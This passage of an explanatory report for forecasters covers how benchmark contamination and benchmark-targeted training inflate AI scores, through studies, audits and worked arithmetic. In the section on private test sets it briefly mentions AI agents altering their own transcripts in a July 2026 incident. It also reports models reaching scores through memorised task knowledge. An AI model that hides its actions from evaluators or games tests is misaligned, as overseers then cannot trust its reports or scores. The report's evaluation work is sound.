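In the earlier example of a leak, the true success rate p is 50%, the share of seen items c is 30%, and the success rate on seen items m is 90% after rounding. The score is then 35% + 27% = 62%, of which contamination adds c(m − p), or 12 points. Contamination can never add more than c(1 − p), so the maximum inflation is smaller for a stronger model. If p were 90% and c were still 30%, the inflation would be at most 3 points.

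The formula also gives limits when m is unknown. If a model scores 62% and has seen 30% of the items, its success rate on unseen items is between 46% and 62%. The lower limit, (62 − 30)/70, assumes the model solves every seen item, and the upper limit assumes exposure doesn't help.

For a jump, what matters is how the inflation differs between the two models. Suppose the true success rate rises from 40% to 60%, and any model that has seen the leaked 30% of items solves 90% of them:

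| Models that saw the leaked items | Old score | New score | Jump in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| New model only | 40% | 69% | 29 |
| Both | 55% | 69% | 14 |
| Old model only | 55% | 60% | 5 |

When both models were trained on leaked test items, both scores are too high but the jump between them is too small, because the old model already did well on those items. Proof that the new model is contaminated therefore doesn't show that its gain is exaggerated, so the forecaster has to test the old model too.

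### Exposure without inflation

A model may do no better on a benchmark item that was in its training data. It might have solved the item anyway, the data might have included the question without the answer, or the model might have retained nothing from one page among billions.

*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much contamination raises the scores of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model averaged 47.2% across six mathematics and science benchmarks after training on half the questions from each, with worked answers from a stronger model. It averaged 38.4% after similar training without those questions. Contaminating half the questions (c = 50%) therefore inflated the average score by 8.8 points, which implies a gain of about 18 points on the seen questions if scores on the unseen ones did not change.

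They also tried adding the questions only in a later stage of reinforcement learning, where the model got a reward for each correct answer but never saw a worked solution. The average was 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had never seen the questions. The reinforcement learning was brief, and longer training might have had an effect. Still, the model saw the questions in both experiments, and only the first inflated its score.

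Evidence of exposure may also concern material other than the test items. Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, which the benchmark's website displays as colours. Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC or colours. They conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model's training. But the public puzzles use the same colours, so this does not show that the model had seen any private ones. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity with the public puzzles helps on the private ones, because the two sets are so similar, but say they can't measure how much.

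### Text overlap

The most direct test is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in test items. Developers can do this, but outsiders can do it only for the few models whose training data is public. A match may be harmless, for example if a web page quotes the question without the answer.

The search also misses paraphrases and translations. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which rephrased test items passed such a filter, yet training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. A developer's report that it removed all matching text therefore rules out only the crudest kind of contamination.

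### Verbatim recall

Outsiders can instead ask a model to recite the test. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI did this for all 500 tasks with its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave another model, GPT-5, the description, official fix and tests for each task, and let it question the target model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach between turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed. Where the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

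All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one Django task, GPT-5.2 received the task's identifier and a fragment saying that the code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It produced the exact condition that the fix added, including a password check that the fragment did not mention. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a changed pattern for valid usernames from little more than the task's identifier.

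The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model quoted, word for word, a comment and a few lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were in the version of the project that a model receives during the test. The prompt had also described the change. The example clearly shows that Opus 4.5 had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it knew the fix.

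OpenAI does not report the share of tasks each model could recall, so the probes give no estimate of c. They also don't show how much recall helped. OpenAI says models that have seen a problem are more likely to solve it, but publishes no success rates. Even with those rates, it would be hard to separate the effects of exposure and difficulty, since widely discussed problems may also be easier.

A model's failure to recite benchmark text is weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated. It can retain the idea of a fix without the text, just as a student can remember that an answer was 12 without remembering how the question was worded.

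### Likelihood and item order

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it usually assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on than to new text of the same kind. Likelihood tests look for this difference. They require the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. They also require comparable items that the model has not trained on, because simple text gets high probabilities even when it is new to the model.

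Oren and colleagues proposed a variant in 2023. The order of items in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. For such a model, the published order would get a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles only 1 time in 100. Few other tests have a known rate of false alarms. However, this test detects only training on the file itself, with the items in order, and would miss a model trained on the same items from scattered forum posts.

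Both kinds of test work badly on reasoning models, which now produce most of the scores a forecaster cares about. Wang and colleagues applied ten detection methods to the models they had contaminated. They measured how often each method ranked a question the model had seen above one it hadn't, which would be 50% by guessing. Before reinforcement learning, the best method reached 89% and a simple likelihood test reached 75%. After a little reinforcement learning on other questions, these figures fell to 80% and 61%, and after more, several methods were close to guessing.

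After reinforcement learning, the evidence of contamination was gone, but the contaminated model's scores were still inflated. It averaged 45.6%, which Wang and colleagues report as 7.1 points of remaining inflation, measured against a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with a clean model that had the same training, the inflation is 5.0 points.

Wang and colleagues trace the concealment to clipping, which limits how far one training step can move a model's probabilities. With clipping, the probabilities for seen and unseen questions moved closer together. When they removed it, the simple likelihood test lost only about 2 points instead of 14. Many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, so a developer could hide contamination without meaning to.

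They then trained four finished reasoning models on the benchmark questions with worked answers, as a last step:

| Model | Average before | Average after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 2.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 9.4 |

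The method that had previously done best now averaged 59%, and most of the others were close to 50%. This seems to be because training raised the models' confidence on the unseen questions about as much as on the seen ones, so there was no gap to detect. This is also a problem for the inflation formula, which assumes that exposure leaves p unchanged.

Researchers contaminated these small models on purpose, and some of the benchmarks have only 30 questions, so the exact gains may not apply elsewhere. But if the methods fail under these favourable conditions, where half of each benchmark is known to be unseen, a forecaster should give very little weight to a likelihood test that finds no contamination in a commercial reasoning model.

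### Items newer than the model

A more reliable approach is to test a model on items that did not exist when it was trained. LiveCodeBench, the collection of programming-contest problems that Meng and colleagues analysed, records when each problem appeared, so evaluators can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The 2024 LiveCodeBench paper found that one of DeepSeek's coding models did far worse on problems that the practice site LeetCode published after the model's release.

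Such a drop might also mean that the later problems are harder. A second model with a later cutoff helps to separate the two explanations. In this invented example, the new problems appeared between the two models' cutoffs:

| Model | Old problems | New problems | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff before the new problems | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Cutoff after the new problems | 70% | 66% | 4 |

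Both sets of problems could have been in the second model's training data, so its 4-point drop suggests that the new ones are slightly harder. If they are harder by the same amount for the first model, the other 11 points of its drop come from exposure. This test covers every way the problems could have entered the training data, including as paraphrases or in forum discussions, and doesn't require access to that data. But it depends on the stated training cutoff, which outsiders can't verify.

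*Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark, a set of 68 problems that nobody was known to have solved by August 2026. A model whose training data ends earlier therefore cannot have learned a solution. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out any problem solved before their training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. The remaining problems will probably be the hardest, so forecasters shouldn't compare a score on the reduced set with an old score on the full one.

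Evaluators can also write a twin of an existing benchmark, with new items of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, and called the twin GSM1k. Several families of smaller models scored noticeably lower on the twin, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Both tests are too easy for current models, but the design is still useful because, if the two sets are equally difficult, the public score minus the twin score equals the inflation, c(m − p). Writing a twin for a benchmark like FrontierMath would cost almost as much as writing the original.

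### Success on tasks that the description doesn't determine

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified produced a rarer kind of evidence from flaws in the tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In about 49, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In about 26, the tests checked for features the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the developers had fixed at the same time. The other seven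 had assorted problems.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's private reasoning shows that it got the name by recalling that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Knowing Django's history is a real skill that a human specialist might also have, but the benchmark is supposed to measure a different one, fixing a bug from its description.

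The flaws roughly limit how high a solver can score without inside knowledge. If it fails all 82 flawed tasks and solves the other 418, it scores 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. The true limit may be a little higher, because a solver can sometimes guess a name. It may also be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, and o3 may have solved some flawed ones from memory.

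This allows a rough estimate of the inflation, which OpenAI does not give. Suppose that the system with the 80.9% score also solved 31 flawed tasks, all of them only through inside knowledge. Without them it would have scored 74.7%, so the inflation would be at least 6 points. Inside knowledge may also have helped on the sound tasks. On the flawed tasks p is about zero, so the success rate there (31 out of 82, or 38%) is an estimate of cm. If exposure was equally common among the sound tasks, the formula gives a p of at least 83% on them. A solver without inside knowledge would then score at least 69% overall, so the inflation would be at most 12 points.

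OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development, and stopped reporting scores on it. The audit is good evidence that recent scores are too high, but it does not show how much of the latest gain was due to exposure. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks. Solving 31 flawed tasks could account for all of that gain if the earlier record holder had solved none of them, or for none of it if the earlier record holder had solved the same 31. Comparing the two systems' results on the flawed tasks would show how much of the gain came from those tasks.

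A forecaster can use the ceiling without more data. The 80.9% score was less than 3 points below it, and at the trend of a point a month, scores would have reached it in about three months. After that, scores would either level off because of the flaws or keep rising because models solve tasks they shouldn't be able to solve. A score of 90%, for instance, would require solving at least 32 of the 82 flawed tasks. A forecaster would learn little about coding ability from either a plateau or a further rise.

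### The replacement benchmark

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's recall probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it, and no model could recite a complete fix. Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter had marked 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%).

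These figures don't give a ceiling as directly as the earlier audit did, because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The agents judged that 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that let incomplete solutions through, and the engineers put the share at 9.4%. Excluding those tasks leaves about 23% to 25% of the benchmark broken, which would put the ceiling at 75% to 77%. The best score was higher than that. Models may have solved some broken tasks from memory, but they may also have guessed well, or the reviewers may have been too quick to call a task broken. The July audit did not test for contamination, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

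A jump of 57 points is much too large for either contamination or broken tests to explain easily, so most of it probably reflects better systems. But the last few points before 80.3% are as hard to interpret as the last few points on SWE-bench Verified. This case also shows that a benchmark can pass recall probes and still be a poor measure for other reasons.

### What a private test set leaves open

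Keeping the items private is the usual remedy for contamination, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it closes only one of five routes. They classify contamination by what reaches the model and by which precaution would stop it:

| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, copied, paraphrased or translated | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | The documents behind the item | Control the sources, or write items that combine several |
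| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | Use outcomes still unknown at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | Change names and numbers, or generate new items |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolate the test environment and review transcripts |

The remedy in each row can fail to prevent the type of contamination in the row below. For example, a private question about which gene causes a disease can't test prediction if the model trained on later papers that name the gene. Distributional contamination includes what this literature also calls soft contamination, and it has no sharp boundary with training on the test task.

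Acquired contamination depends on the particular run. A benchmark's builders can't guarantee that nobody will test an agent with web access switched on, so the evaluator who publishes a score has to report what the agent could reach. Even transcripts may not be enough to rule it out, since the agents in the July 2026 incident altered theirs.

Evaluators rarely describe their contamination controls in full. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers check 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The readers often disagreed, so the percentages are approximate. Even so, forecasters will have to treat the contamination status of most published scores as unknown.

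### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows that a private problem set can still give one developer an advantage. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of 25% on the benchmark, where nearly all earlier attempts by AI had failed. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only then. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

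In the comments on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI staff also denied using them to develop o3. Critics replied that a developer can benefit from the problems without training on them. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* raises the possibility that a developer could use the problems to check a second model that grades steps of reasoning, and then train on that model's grades. No text from the benchmark would enter the training data, so overlap and recall tests would find nothing.

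The scores could also differ for reasons other than contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible explanations for the gap between OpenAI's results and Epoch's own: a stronger scaffold, a larger inference budget and a different subset of problems (180 in one case and 290 in the other).

Epoch AI's answer to the dispute was to withhold some solutions from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three lower tiers but the solutions to only 237 of them. In the hardest tier, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20 entirely. Three OpenAI models provide a comparison, with the GPT-5 Pro figures from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and those for GPT-5.2 Pro from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

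| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (either of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On the hardest tier, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI fairly took the GPT-5.2 Pro result as no evidence of over-fitting, but it is not quite evidence against over-fitting either. If the two sets were equally difficult for the model, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur less than 3% of the time, so the held-out problems are probably easier. That difference in difficulty could hide a modest advantage on the other 28. Comparing scores on the same two sets for models from other developers, who have had access to neither,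 would help check this.

In the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI says the difference is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 points, so the data are consistent with either no advantage or a large one. If access to the solutions caused the full 10-point difference, it would have raised the overall score from 42% to 50%.

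This doubt disappears as scores approach 100%. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected 2026 version. But GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, missing only one problem. It therefore solved all the held-out problems or all but one, which access to solutions can't explain.

Epoch AI also lets the models search the web during this test, because the problems are not public and mathematicians look up papers too. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed. This counts as contamination if the forecast is about how well a model can derive results unaided, but it is a legitimate success if the forecast is about when AI will help with research mathematics.

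### How much a clean result is worth

A clean result, like a null result for a scaffold, rules out only effects large enough for the test to detect. Suppose a model scores 60% on both 200 public items and 200 newly written items matched to them. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the result is compatible with contamination inflating the public score by up to 10 points. That would rule out contamination as the main cause of a 40-point jump, but contamination could still account for all of a 6-point jump. With 1,000 items in each set, the limit falls to about 4 points.

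Several clean results are stronger evidence if the tests work in different ways. Overlap, recall and likelihood tests all depend on particular wording, so they could all miss a paraphrased leak. A clean recall probe combined with equal scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff is much stronger evidence, because the date comparison doesn't depend on wording. Neither check detects answers the model looked up during the run. To check for those, the forecaster needs the run's network settings and transcripts.

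If nobody has tested for contamination, the forecaster should assume a range of score inflation instead of zero. For an old public benchmark drawn from popular repositories, the 6 to 12 points estimated for SWE-bench Verified are a reasonable starting point, though they rest on one audit. For newly written private items, the range can start at zero and be much narrower. Neither range covers training on the test task, which needs a separate allowance.

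## Allowing for training aimed at the benchmark

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without training on the benchmark's own items, by training on the same kind of task. The developer might generate variants of published items with new names and numbers, or build reinforcement-learning environments with automatically graded tasks that resemble the benchmark. Sometimes the training covers only the format, such as choosing one of four lettered answers. Developers may also train toward a benchmark unintentionally, because many choose their training data by checking which mixture gives the best scores on well-known benchmarks.

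Training aimed at a benchmark does make a model better at the kind of task the benchmark contains. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the thin air. A model that has practised on thousands of bug reports will fix more new bugs. It may or may not be better at designing a program from scratch, and many forecasts depend on whether it is.

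### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems. They compared models from before November 2023 with later ones, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining.

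To separate the effect of age from that of computing power, they fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the compute used in pretraining, r is the score from guessing, c marks the compute at which models begin to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

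They then fine-tuned every model, training it further on the same practice data. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, which is not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on plenty of similar data. Models with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning.

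As a check, they took the older models alone and fine-tuned copies of those with at least as much pretraining compute as the smallest newer model. Any difference between copies and originals then had to come from practice:

| Lead in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning all models | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Practised copies of older models over the originals | 8.6 | 22.3 |
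| The same, after fine-tuning both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone can therefore produce a gap of the observed size, and equal fine-tuning removes a gap known to come from practice. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that practice also caused the original gap. Newer models might instead have had better general training data that happened to teach the same things as the fine-tuning.

A second experiment changed only the question format. ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense) are usually scored by which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Under this "cloze" scoring, newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Switching MMLU from lettered options to cloze scoring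 cut the lead from about 7 points to less than 1. The newer models were better at answering lettered questions but don't seem to have more knowledge. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because memorising MMLU items would not help with science questions from another benchmark.

The adjustment also reduces measured progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much newer models had raised the best score available at each level of compute. After equal fine-tuning, this improvement was about a sixth as large on MMLU and a fifth as large on GSM8K.

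It also affects claims of emergence. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of training compute. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so with about a twentieth as much. A sudden rise from chance can therefore mean that a developer added practice, with no threshold of scale involved. (A smoother metric did not remove the sudden rise on MMLU, so this is a separate explanation from the choice of metric.)

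These results come from earlier, openly available models with at most 70 billion parameters, and current models have saturated both tests. The comparison also holds compute constant, so it leaves out gains from using more compute and does not show that AI made little progress in that period. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in 36 instruction and chat models, and on five harder benchmarks.

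### Equal preparation since then

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the adjustment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Model rankings were much more consistent across benchmarks once every model had the same preparation. *Leaderboard Incentives* adds a theoretical argument for the method. In its model of competing developers, current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium (a state in which no developer can gain by changing strategy alone). Under mild conditions, equal fine-tuning creates exactly one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

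The method is hard to apply to a new commercial model because the evaluator needs suitable practice data and must be able to fine-tune the model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues noted in the 2024 version of their paper that correcting for a developer's training on proprietary task data would be difficult.

The choice of training data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset, enough to create or hide a sizeable jump.

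Their alternative needs almost no labelled data. The model first trains on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times and gets a reward whenever an answer agrees with the majority of its attempts. It never sees the correct answers to these questions. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half the questions, the models scored almost as well on the other half.

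They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other researchers had built from it with extra reasoning training. In the published results, those models beat the base model by 27 points on average. After equal preparation, the gap almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model and kept its lead. Different test conditions may explain part of the 27 points, because the scores come from different papers. The models are also tiny by current standards.

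Such results do not prove that the original gains were hollow, because the base model will catch up during equal preparation whether reinforcement learning on mathematics problems teaches mathematics or only the format. Wang and Heckel favour the format explanation, and the majority-vote reward gives it some support because it supplies no correct answers that the model could not already produce. Still, equal preparation mainly shows that practice caused a gap. To find out what the practice taught, an evaluator has to test the models on something else.

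### Soft contamination in the Olmo corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for practice material in Olmo 3's public training data. They searched all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. Software first picked out the texts closest in meaning to each test item. A language model then judged whether each text posed the same task as the item, or a more general task that included it.

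Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one match for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and for all of those in MBPP. Olmo's developers had filtered their data for copies of test items, but no standard filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the matched pairs. The developers weren't necessarily careless, since MBPP's problems call for short, basic functions, and any large collection of code will contain most of them.

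To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on the other half and on a related benchmark:

| Source of the rewritten items | Change on the other half | Related benchmark | Change there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | +20 to +22 points | TrueDetective | 0 to +2 |
| ZebraLogic | −9 to 0 | ARC-Challenge | −1 to +1 |
| MBPP | +7 | HumanEval | +12 |

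Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation when it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks, and they conclude that most of the gains they found are shallow. The table supports this less well than their title suggests. Olmo 3 scores near chance on TrueDetective, so a real improvement might not show there. ZebraLogic and ARC-Challenge are not closely related, since one consists of logic puzzles and the other of science questions, and there was no gain on ZebraLogic to transfer. The gain did transfer in full between MBPP and HumanEval, the best-matched pair, which both test writing short Python functions.

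The evidence that practice helps on unseen items is stronger. The researchers estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples match any given MBPP item, and added rewritten versions of half the MuSR items to ordinary training data at that rate per item. In Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, accuracy on the other half ended up 10 to 11 points higher than after the same training without the added items. For Olmo 3, more than half of the difference arose because the model trained without them got worse late in training. Covering half the benchmark at once also meant that MuSR-like material made up 5% of the data.

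### Why a held-out set misses the gain

Benchmark builders usually draw their public and private items from the same source so that the two sets are equally difficult. Comparing scores on the two sets is therefore a good way to detect leaked items, but it can't detect practice. Like soft contamination, practice raises scores across the whole benchmark, so the gain cancels out when an evaluator subtracts the private score from the public one, even if the entire jump came from practice.

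Researchers at Apple showed in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) that keeping test questions secret does little to prevent training aimed at a benchmark. They ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the highest-ranked pages. The models averaged 62.3% on the tests when the pages were matched to the benchmarks' published training questions, and 62.4% when they were matched to the test questions themselves.

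Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity with the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 helps models solve the private ones. They call this a new form of overfitting and say they can't tell whether developers did it on purpose. They still regard reasoning models' ability to adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks as real progress.

Their report also describes an extreme specialist. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining on general text. That score gives no reason to think it could write an email. A large language model with the same score has many other abilities, but the score alone is not evidence of them.

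ARC Prize responded by switching to interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. This removed the advantage developers had gained from practice on static grids, at least until they could train on similar games. Comparing scores on the public and semi-private games can't show whether developers have done this, because such training would raise both scores.

### The sibling test

A better check is to compare the jump with the change on another benchmark that tests the same skill but that developers had no reason to target, perhaps because it is new, obscure or absent from the tables in their launch announcements. Both models should score well above chance on this second benchmark, and the evaluator should use the same scaffold and budget on both benchmarks.

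In a hypothetical example, a new model raises the score on the target benchmark from 40% to 60%, and on a harder sibling benchmark from 10% to 11.6%. Comparing 20 points with 1.6 would understate the gain on the sibling, because scores near zero move slowly. In logits, the gains are 0.81 and 0.17. A gain of 0.17 logits would raise a score of 40% to 44%, so the difficulty-adjusted comparison is 20 points with 4. If the sibling tests exactly the same skill, 4 of the 20 points reflect improvement that carries over to other tasks, and the other 16 are specific to the target.

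Those 4 points may come from practice that transferred. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether they do, because an ability that transfers is useful whatever its origin.

Siblings rarely match the target perfectly, though. Suppose that in earlier generations, before anyone trained for the target benchmark, models gained 12 adjusted points on the sibling for every 20 on the target. The new model's 4-point gain on the sibling would then correspond to 20 × 4/12, or about 7 points on the target. The part that carries over is then 7 points instead of 4, and the other 13 are specific to the target. If developers have also been training on the sibling's kind of task, the 7-point estimate is too high.

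Sampling error is another problem. If each benchmark has 500 items and all errors are independent, the 95% interval for the sibling's adjusted gain runs from about −5 to +14 points, which is compatible with no transfer or with most of the gain transferring. With an equally difficult sibling, the interval would shrink to between −2 and +10, so it is better to choose one on which the models score near 50%. Using several siblings also helps.

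The Apple researchers ran a real test of this kind on a larger scale. They matched training data to ten standard benchmarks and compared the resulting model with one trained on data from a well-regarded general filter. Both had 7 billion parameters and the same amount of training:

| Training data | Ten targeted benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the ten benchmarks | 66.5% | 44.2% |
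| General filter | 64.8% | 46.3% |

The targeted model gained 1.7 points on its targets and lost 2.1 elsewhere. Anyone who saw only the target scores would have wrongly judged it the more capable model overall. These 39 benchmarks cover many skills, so they test for broad transfer, and that is a harder test to pass than a sibling test.

### Whether developers can target time horizons

Critics have argued that METR's time horizons are open to the same problem. The topics of many of METR's tasks are public, and a large share of the tasks that take people a few hours are cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems. Developers have commercial reasons to train on both, and could buy more practice tasks of the same kind. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

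The range from one to four hours spans two doublings, so it had about seven tasks per doubling. If all tasks count equally, each additional success adds about a seventh of a doubling. That raises the horizon by 10%, which equals 19 days of progress at the 131-day doubling time. Practice that helped a model solve five more of these tasks would raise its horizon by 64%, or about three months of progress. The revised suite has more long tasks, so each one has less effect.

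One of the original METR paper's main authors concedes part of this in METR's note on the limits of the method. He writes that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem, and he accepts that developers can turn anything with automatic grading into a training environment. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic environments than the developers do, which he calls hard.

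His main defence is that the long-run slope matters more than any single model's horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors on a few of them hardly change the slope. This is a good answer to the complaint about 14 tasks but a weaker one to the complaint about targeting, because targeted training that increases every year would steepen the whole trend. If such training accounted for one of the five and a half doublings in a two-year period, the other four and a half would have taken about 160 days each instead of 131.

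METR's results from other fields provide a partial sibling test. The note reports fairly similar horizons for mathematics, so the ability is not confined to METR's own tasks. But mathematics is also easy to grade automatically, and developers train on it heavily. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. This difference in level is partly due to poor perception, and it doesn't show that horizons are growing more slowly for those tasks. A forecaster would learn more by comparing doubling times in fields that developers train on heavily with those in fields they neglect.

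### The case for counting targeted training as capability

One can also object to subtracting these gains at all. Perhaps capability grows because developers train on one kind of task after another until they have covered most of what people want done. A model that has practised everything would be as useful as one that generalises from a few examples. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own work and call it valid, though they doubt that even perfect coverage would fully replace the ability to handle new tasks.

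The Apple experiments give it some support, since they suggest that training aimed at many benchmarks improves general ability more than training aimed at a few. When the researchers matched the training data to the 39 varied benchmarks instead of the standard ten, the model scored slightly higher on those ten than a model trained with the general filter (65.0% against 64.8%). In smaller runs, targeting up to five benchmarks brought little improvement on the others, but scores on the others rose steadily as more targets were added. Targeting a single benchmark could be harmful: a model trained on data matched only to WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

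The forecast should therefore take into account whether developers will train on the work it covers. Chollet and colleagues argue that current methods can reliably automate a task if the training data covers it well and the model can get verifiable feedback. Collecting that data and building the graders costs money, so they expect progress to depend on which tasks are worth the expense, as fixing bugs clearly is. In the invented example, all 20 points would count towards a forecast about the same kind of work as the benchmark. For work that developers have little reason or ability to train on, the 4 to 7 points that carry over are a better guide, though they may still be too high if that work is less similar to the benchmark than the sibling is.

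A low score on a task nobody has trained for can also rise quickly once a developer starts training for it, and a forecaster who extrapolates the earlier trend would miss the rise. Wang and Heckel found that base models did badly on a test of clinical diagnosis from hospital records, but became about as accurate as doctors after training on its questions.

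## How a wrong attribution shifts a forecast date

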